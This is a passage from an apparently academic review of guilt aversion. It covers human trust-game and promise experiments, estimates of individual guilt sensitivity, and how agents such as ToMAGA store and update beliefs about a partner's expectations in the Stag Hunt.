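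### Separating promises from expectations

Promises offer another test. In the two versions of the Californian game in which B could write to A, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of the others. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by saying that a promise makes A expect more, and that B, knowing this, would feel guiltier about breaking it. But the Bs who had promised guessed only about 8 points higher than the others (63 against 55), while their rate of rolling was 46 points higher, so perhaps people simply dislike breaking their word.

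Charness and Dufwenberg argued that a fixed dislike of lying did not explain B's choices. They compared the version in which B could write with the one in which only A could. After accounting for B's guess, they found that Bs who could write were no more likely to roll than Bs who couldn't. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the same stated beliefs that may reflect projection.

Vanberg tested this more directly by varying who had made the promise. His 192 participants in Jena chatted in pairs, and most promised to roll if they became the decider. The computer then picked one of each pair to decide and gave half of the deciders a new partner. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners didn't know, so a partner who had received a promise would expect much the same whether or not they had been switched. Each participant played eight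 rounds, always with new people, and the deciders also guessed what their partner expected.

These are the results for deciders who had promised to roll:

| The decider now faces | Average first-order belief (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| the person they made the promise to | 0.80 | 73% |
| a new partner who received someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| a new partner who received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

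Deciders kept their own promises more often than other people's, although their beliefs about what the partner expected were nearly the same. They also treated new partners who had received a promise the same as those who hadn't, although they knew that those with a promise expected more. If guilt followed expectations alone, the rate of rolling should have followed the column of beliefs, but it didn't. The bottom row covers only 56 decisions. Because participants within a session influenced one another, Vanberg counted each of the six sessions as a single observation, and the preference for keeping one's own promise appeared in all six.

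Guilt may still matter under Vanberg's conclusion. People who break a promise may well feel guilty because of what they owed the other person, rather than because of what that person predicted. This is close to the deontological guilt described by Mancini and Gangemi.

Unlike Vanberg, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied what people who had made a promise thought the other person expected. The promisors' behaviour changed significantly. One way to reconcile the two results is that people care much more about expectations they raised themselves than about those someone else raised. The indifference of Ellingsen and colleagues' deciders would also fit, since they had promised nothing. But the taxi passenger hasn't promised a tip either, so on this reading her guilt must come from something else, such as the custom of tipping.

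### Giving one person many expectations

Several studies address the projection objection in other ways, one of which is statistical. In 2011 Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel estimated how much people would pay to avoid guilt, using some models based on people's stated beliefs and others that assumed equilibrium beliefs. The equilibrium models don't use stated beliefs, so projection in those beliefs can't affect their estimates, but they assume that people's beliefs are correct.

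Another way to rule out projection is to vary the expectation while the decider stays the same. In the trust game of Nihonsugi and colleagues, each volunteer played B, the decider, 45 times, with a different stated belief and different payments each time. The volunteers thought the beliefs came from other players, but the experimenters had set them in advance so that guilt and inequity would vary independently. Volunteers cooperated more when defecting would let the other player down more, even after the researchers allowed for inequity and the volunteers' own earnings. Projection can't explain this, since the volunteers didn't choose the beliefs.

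This apparent guilt aversion may not be purely a response to expectations. The stated beliefs ranged only from 60% to 100%, so some of the variation in let-down came from how much A stood to lose. A volunteer who disliked hurting A, whatever A expected, would therefore also appear guilt averse in this analysis. Volunteers who see the percentage change from trial to trial may also guess that the experimenters want it to affect their choices.

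Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval used three-player games in which player B chooses what to do for each expectation that a partner might hold. The players start with 170, 100 and 30 units of money. In one game, A can entrust 25 units to B, who then sends back either 5 or all 25, and the amount sent back is doubled. C only watches. In other versions the 25 units come from C, or B's transfer goes to C, so that each partner has something at stake in some games and nothing in others. About 26% of the Bs behaved as guilt aversion predicts, giving more when the partner expected more.

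The share was much the same in every version, including those in which B responded to the expectations of someone whose money B's decision couldn't affect. Simple guilt can't explain this, because B couldn't make that person receive less than expected. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that people want to do what someone expects of them, even if the loss from not doing it would fall on a third person. If so, a penalty based on the payoff of the person who holds the expectation covers only part of human guilt.

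### When expectations seem unreasonable

The formula also implies that a higher expectation always means more guilt, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example of a greedy taxi driver suggests otherwise, and experiments support this. Attanasi and colleagues report that Khalmetski (2016), Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) and Danilov and co-authors (2021) all found an upside-down U-shaped curve, with dictators giving less when they thought the recipient expected either very little or too much. Attanasi and colleagues also cite studies which found that trustees are more likely to show guilt aversion when A's expectations seem legitimate.

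A curve of this kind could produce a correlation near zero even if people cared about expectations, because the rise and the fall would cancel out. It doesn't seem to explain the Stockholm result, since the correlation was still only −0.008 when Ellingsen and colleagues left out the six recipients who had expected more than half of the money. Nihonsugi and colleagues' data can't show whether such a curve exists, because even a stated belief of 100% in their game is an expectation of no more than ordinary cooperation.

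### Guilt or fairness

A guilt-averse person and a fair-minded person often do the same thing, so telling the two motives apart requires a game in which they push behaviour in opposite directions. Stringhi (2026) ran such a game with 128 students at Bocconi University. Player A chose whether to continue or stop, while player B chose whether to share or take. In the control group, stopping gave each player €4, sharing gave each €8, and taking gave B €11 and A nothing. In the treatment group, A received twice as much if A stopped (€8) or B shared (€16), while B's payments stayed the same.

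Taking still earns B an extra €3 but now costs A twice as much, so a guilt-averse B has more reason to share, for any given belief about what A expects. But sharing now leaves B €8 behind A, which gives B a new reason not to share if B dislikes having less than A. Sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as inequity aversion predicts.

Bs' beliefs about what A expected also fell. On average, Bs thought A put the chance of sharing at 35% in the control group and 20% in the treatment group. Multiplying these chances by what A stood to get gives let-downs of €2.80 and €3.20. Simple guilt would therefore predict about as much sharing in the treatment group as in the control group, or slightly more, so it can't explain why sharing fell by half. When Stringhi sorted participants by their pattern of choices, only one of the 64 Bs behaved as guilt averse, while about one in seven behaved as inequity averse.

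Attanasi and colleagues found almost the reverse, with 26% of their Bs guilt averse and fewer than 5% inequity averse. Much of the difference probably comes from the games. In the three-player games, nothing B does can make two players equal or change who is richest, so B has little opportunity to act on a concern for fairness. Stringhi's treatment, by contrast, makes the inequality obvious. The proportion of guilt-averse people in one game is therefore a poor guide to the proportion in another.

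A person may also act on different motives at different times. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* (Fareri, 2019) describes a model by van Baar and co-authors in which people switch between guilt aversion and inequity aversion, depending partly on what they stand to gain.

### What brain imaging adds

Brain imaging can help show whether the wish to avoid disappointing someone is distinct from the wish to keep the money. In 2011 Chang and co-authors separated the two motives by modelling the trustee's guilt as the gap between what the trustee thinks the investor expects back and what the trustee returns. According to Fareri, people with greater guilt sensitivity showed more activity in the temporoparietal junction, insula, dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which are linked with social, emotional and control processes.

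Nihonsugi and colleagues scanned 52 of their volunteers during the trust game. Activity in the dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose with the size of the let-down, while activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that responds to rewards, followed inequity. The volunteers' choices also supported treating guilt and inequity separately. The researchers fitted ten models to 30 of each person's trials and tested them on the other 15, and the model that predicted best included money, guilt and inequity. In an earlier experiment, from 2015, weak electrical stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex selectively increased choices based on beliefs, which suggests that the region helps cause such choices.

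These results make it less likely that guilt aversion is simply a concern for fairness. They provide less evidence about theory of mind, because the volunteers in the scanner were shown A's belief on a screen and had to weigh it but not infer it. An artificial agent usually has to infer what others expect.

### Fitting a sensitivity to each person

In *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* (Gong, Brazil and colleagues, 2019), 63 participants each played the trustee for 30 rounds with different investors. An investor could send up to €10, which the experimenters multiplied by four. The participant had to estimate how much the investor expected back and then decide how much to return. The estimates were good, if a little high. On average, investors expected 39% of the money, participants thought they expected 44%, and participants returned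 36%.

The researchers adapted Chang and co-authors' model and fitted it to each person's choices. A participant's utility is

*U* = (1 − *w*) × money kept − *w* × let-down

where *w* lies between 0 and 1. (Gong and colleagues write it as θ, but it isn't on the same scale as the θ used so far.) Dividing by 1 − *w* gives the earlier formula, with θ = *w*/(1 − *w*).

People don't always choose the option with the highest utility, so the model turns utilities into probabilities. The probability of returning an amount is proportional to *e* raised to the power φ*U*. If φ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as φ grows, the person chooses the best option more often. The researchers then searched for the values of *w* and φ that made each person's choices most probable.

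The average *w* was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.17 and a range from 0.13 to 0.91. The average corresponds to a θ of about 0.75, meaning that a person loses about 0.75 units of utility per unit of let-down, and the range corresponds to θ from about 0.15 to 10. After the game, participants rated how guilty they would have felt had they returned less. Those with a higher *w* gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.38), so the fitted *w* is somewhat related to the guilt that people anticipate.

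Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits tended to have a lower *w* (correlation −0.28), but their estimates of what investors expected didn't differ reliably from other people's. They seemed to know what others expected but care less about it. The correlation is weak, and it didn't appear with another questionnaire about the same traits. The estimate and its weight can vary separately, which is the interesting part for a designer.

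In this model, returning one more euro lowers the trustee's utility from money by 1 − *w* and, as long as the investor expects more, lowers guilt by *w*. The trustee's best choice is therefore to return exactly what the investor expects if *w* is above one half, and nothing if it is below. People often return something in between, which the model can explain only as randomness. A guilt penalty that grew faster than the let-down would make partial returns a reasonable choice.

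Nihonsugi, Tanaka and Haruno (2022), in *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom*, ran the 45-trial game online with 294 people in Korea and 347 in the UK. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each motive changes the odds of cooperating. They divided the coefficient for guilt by the coefficient for money to get θ, and divided the coefficient for inequity by the coefficient for money to get the sensitivity to inequity. These ratios can be compared with those from the earlier Japanese samples.

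| Sample | Guilt sensitivity | Inequity sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, in the scanner (52 people) | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Japan, online (4,723 people) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Korea, online | women 0.40, men 0.65 | 0.24 |
| UK, online | women 0.48, men 0.79 | 0.39 |

Men were more sensitive to guilt than women in Korea and the UK, as they had been in Japan, but the reasons may differ between countries. In the UK and Japan, guilt aversion in men was associated with conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes following rules, while in Korea it was associated with neuroticism. These associations are tentative because the Korean and British participants answered only two questions per trait, but they suggest that some of what the model measures as guilt about expectations is respect for a rule.

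All these models leave most of the behaviour unexplained. In Korea and the UK, a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 was about 0.06. Guilt that doesn't depend on expectations may explain some of the rest. Bracht and Regner (2013), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, found that people who tend to judge their own misdeeds harshly acted more generously than their first-order beliefs and promises predicted.

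### What a designer can take from people

The human evidence gives some support to a penalty proportional to how far the agent falls short of its partner's expectations. When those expectations are ordinary, a linear penalty with one weight per person describes part of people's behaviour, and adding a term for inequity improves the fit. The model would match people better if the penalty stopped growing, or even shrank, once the partner expected more than seems reasonable, and if it were larger when the agent itself had raised the expectation. Both changes need information that the simple formula doesn't use, such as a standard of what is reasonable and a record of what the agent has said.

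Average guilt weights lie between about 0.3 and 0.8, so people typically mind losing one unit themselves more than letting someone else down by one unit. The variation between people matters at least as much as the average. Many people show no guilt aversion in a given game, and a few have weights far above 1, so a population of agents that all had the average weight would behave quite unlike a group of people. Mehta and Shah have already given learning agents a guilt weight taken from human data.

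It is less certain that such a number applies to the Stag Hunt. Nearly all of these estimates describe a trustee who holds someone else's money and moves second. Attanasi and colleagues argued in 2014 that guilt may be active only in that role, and neither player in the Stag Hunt has it. If the estimates carry over, they are close to the level at which guilt would start to matter. The earlier threshold of 0.4, for an agent with both beliefs at one half, is almost equal to the figure for Korean women and about half the figure for British men. The threshold of 1.43, for an agent that doubts its partner, is higher than any average in the table.

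## Storing and updating the two beliefs

The calculations so far assumed known values for the agent's zero-order belief (*p*, the chance that its partner hunts stag) and its first-order belief (*q*, the chance its partner gives to the agent hunting stag). In practice, the agent has to estimate both from past rounds. ToMAGA does this with a modified version of a model that de Weerd and colleagues built for competitive games such as rock-paper-scissors.

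### Learning from the other's moves

De Weerd's zero-order agent stores a probability for each move its opponent could make. If the game has several stages, it stores a separate set for each stage. To choose a move, it works out the average payoff of each option under these probabilities, including what it could still win later, and picks the option with the highest average.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent expects rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Playing rock is then worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the agent plays paper.

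After each round the agent revises every probability:

new probability = (1 − λ) × old probability + λ × (1 for the move the opponent made, 0 for the others)

The learning speed λ lies between 0 and 1. If the opponent plays paper and λ is 0.6, the probability of paper rises from 0.3 to 0.72, while rock falls to 0.2 and scissors to 0.08. Statisticians call this exponential smoothing. Older moves count for less and less, and at λ = 1 only the latest move counts.

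### Taking the other's place

A first-order agent also stores the probabilities it thinks its opponent assigns to the agent's own moves. It updates them with the same formula, using the moves it has made. It then computes what it would do in the opponent's place if it held those beliefs.

In de Weerd and colleagues' example, the agent thinks its opponent expects rock from it with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. Against those odds, rock would earn the opponent −0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1, so the agent predicts paper. But its memory of the opponent's moves still makes rock the most likely. A number *c*, the agent's confidence in its first-order reasoning, settles how much each source counts:

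blended probability = (1 − *c*) × zero-order probability + *c* × (1 for the predicted move, 0 for the others)

With *c* at 0.9, the blend gives probabilities of 0.93 for paper, 0.05 for rock and 0.02 for scissors. The agent plays scissors, whereas a zero-order agent with the same memory would have played paper.

Confidence starts at zero with a new opponent. After each round it becomes (1 − λ)*c* + λ if the first-order prediction was right and (1 − λ)*c* if it was wrong. If the opponent plays paper as predicted, confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.96. Against an opponent who plays without any beliefs, the predictions tend to fail, and the agent relies again on its memory of what the opponent has done.

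In this model the first-order belief is a weighted average of the agent's own past moves, and nothing else can change it. The traveller in the taxi knows from local custom what the driver expects, even on her first ride, but this agent would have to leave a few tips before it supposed that anyone expected one. A promise wouldn't affect its estimate either.

The agent also assumes that the other player learns at the same speed as it does. De Weerd and colleagues found that this assumption does little harm in rock-paper-scissors, where the first-order belief only has to produce the right predicted move. The error matters more for guilt, which depends on the size of the probability. For example, an agent with a λ of 0.5 might hunt stag for a long time and then hunt hare twice. It would think its partner's expectation of stag had dropped to 0.25, but if the partner's λ is really 0.1, the expectation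 is still 0.81. If the agent then hunts hare in the next round while its partner hunts stag, the partner would be let down by about 32, but the agent would estimate 10.

### ToMAGA's version

Nguyen and colleagues use labels for whole policies instead of moves, because in a hunt on a grid, a step to the left reveals little about whether the partner means to cooperate. ToMAGA stores the probabilities that the partner's policy is "cooperative" or "uncooperative", and the probabilities that the partner expects a cooperative or uncooperative policy from the agent. Each pair adds up to 1, so one number for each belief, *p* and *q*, is enough.

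When an episode ends, the agent learns both labels and goes through five steps:

1. It predicts the partner's choice from *q*. Cooperating would earn the partner 40*q* on average, and not cooperating 20 + 10*q*. The agent predicts whichever is larger.
2. It updates its confidence as de Weerd's agent does, with λ as the learning speed.
3. It blends the two sources, using the new confidence. The blend is (1 − *c*)*p* + *c* if it predicted cooperation and (1 − *c*)*p* if it didn't.
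4. It stores the blend as its new *p*.
5. It moves *q* towards its own label. The new *q* is (1 − *c*)*q* + *c* if the agent cooperated and (1 − *c*)*q* if it didn't.

These beliefs go into the guilt penalty and the learning signal, which shape the agent's behaviour over many episodes. In de Weerd's model, by contrast, the agent uses such beliefs directly to choose its next move.

In the first step, the agent models its partner as a selfish hunter with the usual break-even point of two-thirds. It therefore predicts that the partner will cooperate only if it thinks the partner is more than two-thirds sure that the agent will cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a guilt-averse agent doesn't know whether the other is guilt averse too, so the model can be wrong when two such agents meet. If all their beliefs are at one half and their guilt sensitivities are above 0.4, both have reason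 to hunt stag, yet each predicts that the other will hunt hare.

### Three rounds of the Stag Hunt

Nguyen and colleagues don't give a learning speed or a starting confidence. For illustration, let λ be 0.5 and let confidence start at zero, as it does in de Weerd's model. The agent begins with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6. It hunts stag in all three rounds, while its partner hunts hare, then stag, then hare.

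**Round 1.** With *q* at 0.6, stag would earn the partner 24 and hare 26, so the agent predicts hare. The prediction is correct, and confidence rises to 0.5. The blend lowers *p* to 0.25, and the agent's own stag hunting raises *q* to 0.8.

In round 2, stag would earn the partner 32 and hare 28. The agent predicts stag and is right again, so confidence rises to 0.75. The new *p* is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75, or about 0.81, and *q* rises to 0.95.

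In round 3, the agent again predicts stag, but the partner hunts hare. Confidence falls to 0.375, and the new *p* is 0.625 × 0.8125 + 0.375, or about 0.88.

The partner has just abandoned the hunt, and the agent has become more certain that the partner is cooperative. De Weerd's rule gives a different result for the same moves:

| After | Partner's move | Predicted move | Confidence (both models) | ToMAGA *p* | ToMAGA *q* | De Weerd *p* | De Weerd *q* |
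|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Round 1 | hare | hare | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Round 2 | stag | stag | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Round 3 | hare | stag | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

### A belief that follows the prediction

De Weerd's agent keeps its memory separate from its prediction. It always moves the memory towards what the opponent did, and it calculates the blend again for each choice, then discards it. In the example, the blend such an agent would act on falls from 0.91 before the third round to 0.57 after it, which is low enough for a selfish hunter to switch to hare.

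ToMAGA, by contrast, writes the blend back into memory. The partner's actual conduct affects *p* only by raising or lowering confidence, which changes how far *p* moves towards the prediction but not which way it moves. As long as *q* is below two-thirds, *p* can't rise, even if the partner hunts stag every time.

If confidence also starts at zero, the agent may learn nothing. Suppose *p* and *q* are both one half and both hunters go for the stag. The agent wrongly predicts hare, so its confidence stays at zero and neither belief changes. If both hunters keep choosing stag, every round repeats the first and the agent never comes to expect it. Under de Weerd's rule with λ = 0.5, both beliefs would reach 0.75 after one round. ToMAGA can avoid this problem with a higher starting confidence. From 0.5, two wrong predictions raise *q* to about 0.67, just above two-thirds, and the third prediction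 is right.

This could be a notation error, and the programs Nguyen and colleagues ran may have updated *p* from the observed label. But the same rule appears in the earlier workshop version of their paper. There they also describe the model as a special case of ARIMA(0,1,1), a standard forecasting method in which each forecast corrects the last one by a fixed share of its error. That description fits de Weerd's rule but not the printed one, in which the share varies and *p* isn't corrected towards the observation.

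If the experiments followed the printed rule, some of the cooperation may come from built-in optimism. An agent that keeps hunting stag pushes *q* above two-thirds, so it predicts that its partner will hunt stag and raises *p*, whatever the partner actually does. This resembles the projection that critics suspected in the early trust-game experiments. The optimism can be useful in a Stag Hunt, because hunting stag succeeds if both hunters are optimistic, but it is risky with a partner who prefers hares.

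### Confidence as a learning rate

In de Weerd's model, λ sets how fast all beliefs change, and confidence only sets how much weight predictions get relative to memory. ToMAGA uses confidence for both. How fast it revises its belief about what the partner expects therefore depends on how well it has been predicting the partner. There is no obvious reason for this dependence, since the agent always knows its own label, even when its partner is hard to predict.

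The effect is largest in a settled partnership. Suppose λ is 0.1 and both hunters go for the stag for 30 rounds, with the agent predicting correctly each time. Its confidence climbs from zero to about 0.96, and *q* is close to 1. If the agent then hunts hare once, *q* drops to about 0.04 under ToMAGA's rule, so the agent believes that its partner of 30 rounds now hardly expects it to cooperate. Under de Weerd's rule, *q* would drop to about 0.9, which seems more plausible for most partners. The difference matters for guilt because an agent that thinks its partner expects nothing of it won't believe it has let that partner down.

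Low confidence causes the opposite problem. An agent that keeps mispredicting its partner almost stops revising *q*, so it may keep attributing to the partner an expectation that the agent's recent behaviour has undermined. Using λ to update *q*, as de Weerd and colleagues do, would avoid both problems without an extra parameter.

### Labels that the environment supplies

The agent updates these beliefs after it has learned whether its partner's policy was cooperative. This is easy to learn in the one-shot game, because the policy is a single visible choice. In longer games it is probably the hardest part of the problem, and Nguyen and colleagues avoid it by assuming that both agents can observe whether a policy is labelled cooperative.

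The formal definition calls a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the two agents' total reward over time, and a single policy cooperative if it belongs to at least one such pair. To apply this definition, an observer would need to know the highest total reward the two agents could achieve and what the partner would have done in situations that never came up, so the assumption covers both.

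In practice, Nguyen and colleagues label agents by outcome. On the 4 × 4 grid, two agents that catch the stag together are both cooperative, and an agent that takes a hare is uncooperative. If one hunts stag while the other hunts hare, the stag hunter counts as cooperative. An agent that hunts neither before the episode ends is labelled "unknown", which the two-label update doesn't cover. Guilt is supposed to arise when an agent abandons a partner that is hunting the stag. Because a lone hunter can't catch the stag, the abandoned partner's label has to depend on where it went or was heading.

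In the larger Island game, two agents can collect small treasures alone or fight a dangerous beast together. An agent is labelled cooperative if it attacks the beast at least once in an episode, so one that strikes once and then leaves its partner to be killed gets the same label as one that stays to the end. The labels are also assigned only after the episode ends, so the agent can't use them to notice partway through that its partner has started going after the smaller rewards.

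Other researchers have built agents that infer a partner's cooperativeness themselves. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that considers whether its partner is selfish, altruistic, or a reciprocator like itself, who values others' payoffs to the extent that it believes they do the same. The agent works out how likely each type would have been to make the observed move and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

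In their example, players take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other player 3. Suppose Bob starts with a 50% belief that Alice is a reciprocator and 25% for each of the other two types, and that players choose at random 2.5% of the time. If Alice keeps her money on the first move, Bob's belief that she is selfish rises to about 96%. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, that belief is only about 33%, because a reciprocator would have done the same. Labelling her "uncooperative" in both cases would lose this difference. The designer must still list the possible types, and the method works less well when the partner's type isn't listed.

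In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent trains a neural network on the partner's past actions to predict how the partner will respond to each move the agent might make, without using labels or types. To detect defection, it compares the value it gets from the partner's actual move with the value it would expect from a partner who followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds up the shortfalls, and when the total passes a threshold it defects for a set number of steps before cooperating again.

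In a repeated Stag Hunt, this agent and a partner trained with a standard selfish algorithm reached a combined reward of 7.98 out of a possible 8, while two selfish learners reached a combined 4. This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need labels in a small game where it sees every move. But the network supplies only the zero-order belief of the two that guilt needs, since it predicts how the partner will act without representing what the partner expects.

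An agent can misjudge its partner even when it sees every move. In Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, a small language model played 50 rounds of Stag Hunt with scripted partners and had to say whether each was cooperative. Its answers scored 0.52 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, and 0.34 when the partners sometimes acted out of character. When the model first had to rate its partner on traits such as trustworthiness and ability, citing evidence, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.80. A simple tally of the partner's moves would probably do at least as well in this game, so the low scores may reflect the model more than the difficulty of the task. However, the scripted partners could also try to cooperate and fail, and a label based on outcomes, like Nguyen and colleagues' label for a joint catch,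 would miss those attempts.

### More than two agents

With a third agent present, the agent must also model what its partners expect of each other, because Bob's actions and the payoff he expects both depend on what he thinks Carol will do. *The Minds of Many* (von der Osten, Kirley and Miller, 2017) extended de Weerd's model to cover this, and Nguyen and colleagues use the extended beliefs in a four-agent version of the Island game.

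Each agent keeps a zero-order belief about every other agent. For each of the others, it also keeps a first-order belief about what that agent expects from everyone else, with a separate confidence. With *n* agents, each one holds *n* − 1 zero-order beliefs and (*n* − 1)² first-order beliefs. It moves them all towards the observed actions at speed λ, as in de Weerd's original model. When Carol acts, the agent updates both its own belief about Carol and its belief about what Bob expects from her.

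Memory is the smaller problem. To value a single move, the agent has to consider every combination of moves the others could make, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Von der Osten and colleagues gave their agents ten possible actions. ToMAGA's two labels reduce the work a great deal, which is an advantage of such coarse beliefs:

| Agents | Zero-order beliefs | First-order beliefs | Combinations with ten actions | Combinations with two labels |
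|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 1 billion | 512 |
| 50 | 49 | 2,401 | 10⁴⁹ | about 560 trillion |

Von der Osten and colleagues keep the calculation manageable with a method based on how people stereotype. Their agent averages each other agent's actions over the last ten rounds, divides the range of possible actions into a few equal bands, and treats all the agents in a band as a single opponent. It repeats the sorting at intervals. The amount of computation then depends on the number of bands and no longer on the number of agents.

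They tested this in a simulated fishery of 10 to 50 agents, each deciding how much effort to put into catching fish from a shared stock. In a sample run with ten agents, four of which acted at random, the random agents mostly ended up in the middle bands and the others in the lowest, so the sorting picked out a real difference. But it was sensitive to where the boundaries fell, and profits dropped with two bands because the agents' typical behaviour lay close to the dividing line. When the agents had to learn the payoffs as they went, those with only zero-order beliefs did better than those with first-order beliefs.

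Grouping has a further drawback for guilt, because the bands sort agents by what they do, and two agents who act alike may expect very different things. Suppose two partners in the same band each receive 20, when one expected 35 and the other 5. The first is let down by 15 and the second not at all. If the agent treats them as one partner with an average expectation of 20, it finds no let-down. Averaging expectations can hide guilt but can't create it, because a surplus for one person never cancels a shortfall for another.

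Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reduce the number of beliefs in another way, by having agents track what each group of players has observed together. Alice models Bob's beliefs as what an outsider would conclude from the events she and Bob both saw, so she doesn't need a separate model of Bob modelling Carol modelling her.

The same shortcut would work for von der Osten's beliefs whenever everyone sees every action. Each time Carol acts, all the beliefs about Carol move towards the same action at the same speed, so the differences between them are multiplied by 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the fishery, less than a thousandth of the original difference remains after ten rounds. By then, the 81 first-order beliefs of an agent in a group of ten amount to little more than ten separate estimates, one for each agent's behaviour. An agent needs the full set only if the agents see different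 things, for instance if Bob saw the agent leave for the hare and Carol didn't.

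## Choosing a richer or deeper model of the other agent

De Weerd and colleagues designed belief counters that Nguyen and colleagues adapted for ToMAGA. An agent using these counters tallies past moves and assumes that its partner reasons in a simple, fixed way. This takes little computation, but the agent can't recognise a partner who learns more slowly than it does, plans further ahead or is guilt averse too. Agents with richer models can, though these models need more computation and more assumptions. Some of them also have a parameter called "guilt" that measures something else.

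### Inferring how deeply the partner reasons

In the model that Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) present in *Game Theory of Mind*, the agent has to infer how deeply its partner reasons. A player with a first-order policy ignores the other's goals, a player with a second-order policy assumes that the other has a first-order policy, and so on. They count from one, so their first-order player corresponds to the order-0 agent of Mu and colleagues. Each policy assigns a probability to every possible move, and better moves are more probable.

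The agent starts by treating every order up to some limit as equally likely. After each move by the partner, it applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of order *k* = old probability of order *k* × probability that a player of order *k* would make that move ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all orders, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent then plays one order above the most probable one.

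Suppose the agent considers only orders 1 and 2. At the partner's position, a first-order player would step towards the stag with probability 0.3 and a second-order player with probability 0.6. One step towards the stag raises the agent's probability that the partner is second-order from 0.5 to 0.67, and three steps with the same probabilities raise it to 0.89.

Yoshida and colleagues simulated a Stag Hunt on a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit near the start and the stag further along. Identifying a partner of fixed order took about 60 moves, because the way to the stag also leads to the rabbit. All the hunters were selfish, but two with low-order policies ended up at the rabbit and two with high-order policies ended up at the stag. A low-order hunter values the stag only when the other hunter is already close to it. A higher-order hunter can work out that such a partner will follow it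 to the stag.

A deeper model of the other agent doesn't help in the one-shot game, where neither hunter sees the other's move before choosing. A selfish hunter whose partner chooses at random does better with hare. A selfish hunter who expects its partner to choose hare also does better with hare, so each further level of reasoning leads to the same choice. Guilt can make the hunter with the random partner choose stag instead, if its sensitivity to guilt is above the earlier threshold of 0.4.

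Six volunteers also hunted on a two-dimensional grid with two computer partners, one that mostly chased rabbits and one that cooperated. A model that keeps re-estimating the partner's depth of reasoning fitted the volunteers' moves better than any model of fixed depth. But Yoshida and colleagues note that agents that make no inferences about each other can produce the same behaviour if they have a more prosocial utility function. A shallow agent with guilt could therefore behave just like a deep selfish one. This is partly good news for a designer, because changing the utility function takes much less computation than adding depth.

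Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, go further and let the agent learn how its opponent learns. Their simplest agent, 0-ToM, estimates how likely its opponent is to choose each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It learns faster when it is more uncertain. A 1-ToM agent assumes that it faces a 0-ToM opponent, but doesn't know how quickly that opponent revises its beliefs or how randomly it acts. A *k*-ToM agent with *k* above 1 doesn't know its opponent's level either, and goes through three steps:

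1. For each level below its own, it predicts what an opponent of that level would do.
2. It sees the actual move and raises the probability of the levels that predicted it well.
3. It corrects its estimates of the opponent's learning speed and randomness, separately for each level. The corrections are larger for levels it considers likely.

This could fix a weakness of the belief counters, which assume that the partner learns as fast as the agent. But it may still be hard to tell from the partner's moves how strongly they expect the agent's help. A selfish hunter goes for the stag whether they are 70% or 95% sure of that help, yet if the agent hunts hare, the let-down is 28 at 70% and 38 at 95%. Better inference from moves would hardly narrow that range.

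Devaine and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. Twenty-six participants played 60 rounds against each of four programs in each of two versions of a game. In one version they believed they were playing hide-and-seek against other people, and in the other they believed they were choosing between two slot machines. In hide-and-seek they won about 1.8 more rounds than they lost, while at the slot machines they lost about 1.3 more than they won. The difference was greatest against the 1-ToM program and absent against a program that didn't learn. People apparently model another mind only when they think there is one, so a human partner who sees an artificial agent as just a device may not have the expectations that the agent attributes to them.

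### Nesting one player's plan inside the other's

An agent that plans several rounds ahead must also predict how its moves will change the partner's beliefs. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, modelled such agents in a ten-round trust game. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends some to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to return.

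Each player has one of three "guilt" types, with a parameter α of 0, 0.4 or 1, and neither knows the other's type. A level-0 player tries to infer the partner's type, and a level-1 player also models what the partner is inferring about the level-1 player.

The players keep a count for each type, starting at 1. After each action by the partner, they add to each type's count the probability that this type would have acted that way. If the three types would have made the observed return with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the counts become 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and the probability of the most "guilty" type rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Bayes' rule would have raised it to 0.60, so this approximation changes the players' beliefs much more gradually.

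To choose a move, a player draws a partner type from these beliefs, simulates the coming rounds with such a partner, and records the total payoff. The player repeats this many times, gradually trying the moves with higher payoffs more often. This method allowed Hula and colleagues to simulate players who plan seven rounds ahead, whereas earlier versions of the model were limited to two.

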